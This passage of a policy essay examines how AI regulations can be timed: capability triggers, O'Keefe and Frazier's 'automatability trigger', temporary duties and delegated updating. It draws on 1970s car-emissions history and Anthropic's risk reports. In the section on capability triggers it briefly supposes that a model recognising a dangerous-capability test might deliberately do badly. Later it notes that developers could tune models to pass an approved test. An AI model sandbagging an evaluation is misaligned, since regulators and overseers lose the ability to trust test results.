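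GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. It adds that the value of Anthropic's change depends on how the company carries it out and how competitors react. This view is fair to Anthropic, but the change also shows how little the public can rely on a trigger that a company can rewrite when the next level becomes too hard to meet.

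The company also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts chosen by Anthropic will review some of these reports. Even under California's SB 53, the developer writes the framework that the state enforces. A legislator who wanted a firmer trigger could give the decision to a public testing body. That body would face the same ambiguous evidence, but it wouldn't lose sales by deciding that a model was dangerous.

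This kind of trigger has no date for companies to postpone. If it covers every model above the threshold, it also gives them little reason to rush out a dangerous one. The worst side effect is gaming, since a developer can avoid the duty by testing half-heartedly, and a model that recognizes the test might deliberately do badly. Companies would probably still lobby, but over where to set the threshold.

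### Duties that start when compliance is cheap

AI may soon do much of the work of complying with AI rules, such as testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger", which would delay a duty until AI tools can do most of the compliance work below a set cost. The two usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they hope the idea will appeal to both sides.

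Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain models without permission. It covers a model if the computing used to train it cost more than $10 million and the model gives an untrained person significant help in making a pathogen. Help is significant if it raises the chance of success by 50 percent or cuts the cost by 50 percent, compared with using the internet alone. Human experts currently do much of the work of measuring this, and a large developer can afford that work more easily than a small one.

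The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated test met all of these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | At most 1% |
| Dangerous models missed | At most 1% |
| Price | At most $10,000 per model |
| Availability | Open to every covered company on fair terms |
| Output | A summary that a person can easily check |

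Suppose that in March 2027 a test is accurate enough but costs $40,000, and its price halves every six months. The price reaches $10,000 in March 2028, and if the Secretary decides at once, the law applies in April. But if the cheap test misses 3 percent of dangerous models and never improves, the law never applies, even if models become much more dangerous.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities may arrive before compliance becomes cheap. The trigger would then delay the rule when people most need it. A fixed latest start date, like the one in the European Commission's rejected trigger for high-risk systems, would limit this risk.

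The accuracy condition would also be hard to meet. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, an examiner would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single mistake, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Read literally, the condition would require hundreds of dangerous models to exist before the law could restrict the export of one. Examiners could make variants of a few dangerous models, but a test that catches those might miss a new kind of dangerous model. The draft allows "reasonable discretion", so the Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but companies could then challenge the decision.

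O'Keefe and Frazier warn that someone could also use the test's results to train a model to be better at designing pathogens.

This kind of trigger works better for routine duties with plenty of data, such as keeping records or checking a hiring tool for bias. It doesn't help where a law requires human judgment or a fixed waiting time. O'Keefe and Frazier present their wording as an illustration and cite no law that has used such a trigger.

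This design weakens a common argument for postponement, that a rule costs small companies too much. It also gives software firms a reason to build compliance tools, as the 1970 limits gave Johnson Matthey a reason to develop catalysts. Governments could strengthen that incentive by promising to buy tools that meet a set standard. But developers that oppose the rule would gain if the tools stayed expensive, and they would have little reason to comply early. They could also release downloadable models before the trigger, a form of pre-buying that nobody can undo. Once the test was available to everyone, they could tune their models to pass it.

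### Lighter duties during the wait

When the EPA delayed the 1975 limits, it replaced the old ones with temporary limits, which were stricter for California. The decision is reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 limits | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
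| Temporary 1975 limits, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Temporary 1975 limits, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original 1975 limits | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

For hydrocarbons, the temporary limits required more than half of the reduction originally planned between 1974 and 1975, and about four-fifths of it in California. The EPA expected the California limits to require catalytic converters on every passenger car sold there. Californians bought about 10 percent of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce converters without risking their whole output. The agency feared that starting nationwide would cause parts shortages and assembly defects. Ford and General Motors had proposed starting in California, and the EPA required them to do so.

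Time reported in 1973 that environmentalists warned carmakers would stall endlessly unless the government held them to the deadline. The environmentalists were partly right, because a temporary limit gives companies an obvious alternative to the final one. A June 1975 memo recorded that President Gerald Ford preferred a five-year extension of the limits then in force (White House, 1975).

Temporary duties reduce pre-buying because they divide one large price increase into smaller ones. They also help companies that prepared early by making their competitors do some of the work. But they also lead to more lobbying to make the temporary level permanent.

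The EU could have used this approach for hiring tools by starting the simplest duties in August 2026. It could also have copied the California experiment by applying the full rules first to tools for public employers. Regulators would then have had fewer vendors to help, and other vendors could have learned from the results.

### Published progress and rewards for early action

Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent study of progress toward the 1975 limits, rather than relying on carmakers' own reports. The Academy concluded in January 1972 that the technology wasn't yet available, though larger manufacturers might meet the limits with cleaner fuel, replacement converters and averaging across cars. The court later relied on this conclusion in ruling against the EPA. Honest progress reports can therefore support a delay, but they can also help prevent one, as the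 Basel Committee's figures did by showing that large banks had almost no shortfall left.

Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest equivalent in AI. The company promises to describe in them any gap between its current safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. Unlike the Basel figures, these reports name the company, but Anthropic wrote the standard and assesses itself against it.

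Publishing each company's progress encourages early compliance only if someone who reads the figures can penalize a company that is behind. Publication also makes it harder for companies to exaggerate how unready they are, which should make lobbying for postponement less effective. But companies can game the figures, as banks do when they improve their ratios for the reporting date.

Credits, which Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend as a remedy for pre-buying, reward early compliance directly. A clean engine can offset a dirty one, but AI harms often can't be offset this way. For example, a fair hiring tool doesn't help an applicant whom another vendor's tool unfairly rejected.

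A better reward for AI companies would be easier treatment by regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest fewer inspections for companies that properly use an approved compliance tool, or a presumption that they are complying unless the regulator shows otherwise. They would deny this protection to companies that give the tool incomplete or misleading information. A law could offer similar benefits to vendors that comply before the deadline. These vendors would then have a reason to oppose postponing the rule, since a later start would make their reward less valuable.

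Such rewards could still go to companies for doing what they would have done anyway. They also encourage vendors to install an approved tool and ignore its warnings, so regulators would have to inspect some of the rewarded companies too.

### Updating details without a new law

A legislature can fix the goal and the date but let a regulator change the technical details. The EPA did this after 1970. Because lead damages catalysts, it required gasoline with less lead, and it proposed letting manufacturers replace the catalytic converter once during the 50,000-mile test. The D.C. Circuit thought such changes treated manufacturers more or less evenly, unlike a late relaxation of the limits.

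Test assumptions can also make a car seem cleaner than it is in ordinary use. The EPA assumed regular maintenance during the test, and the court asked whether ordinary drivers would pay for it. The court also ruled that the agency couldn't apply the 1975 car limits to light trucks, because Congress had meant them for passenger cars. An EU court later limited the Commission's discretion in a similar way, holding that it could write a road test but not change the emissions limit.

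The text of California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, defined the models it would cover as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. The cost threshold would have protected small companies as computing became cheaper, but it would also have prevented the agency from covering a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train.

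Delegated updating resists gaming better than the other designs, provided the regulator changes its tests often, which the EU failed to do with its laboratory test for cars. It also weakens the argument that lawmakers must reopen an outdated rule, and reopening a rule is often a chance to postpone it. However, lobbying may move to the regulator, where fewer people notice it, and companies may delay compliance if they expect the details to change again.

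The regulator also has to use its power, which the European Commission has been slow to do with the AI Act's computing threshold.
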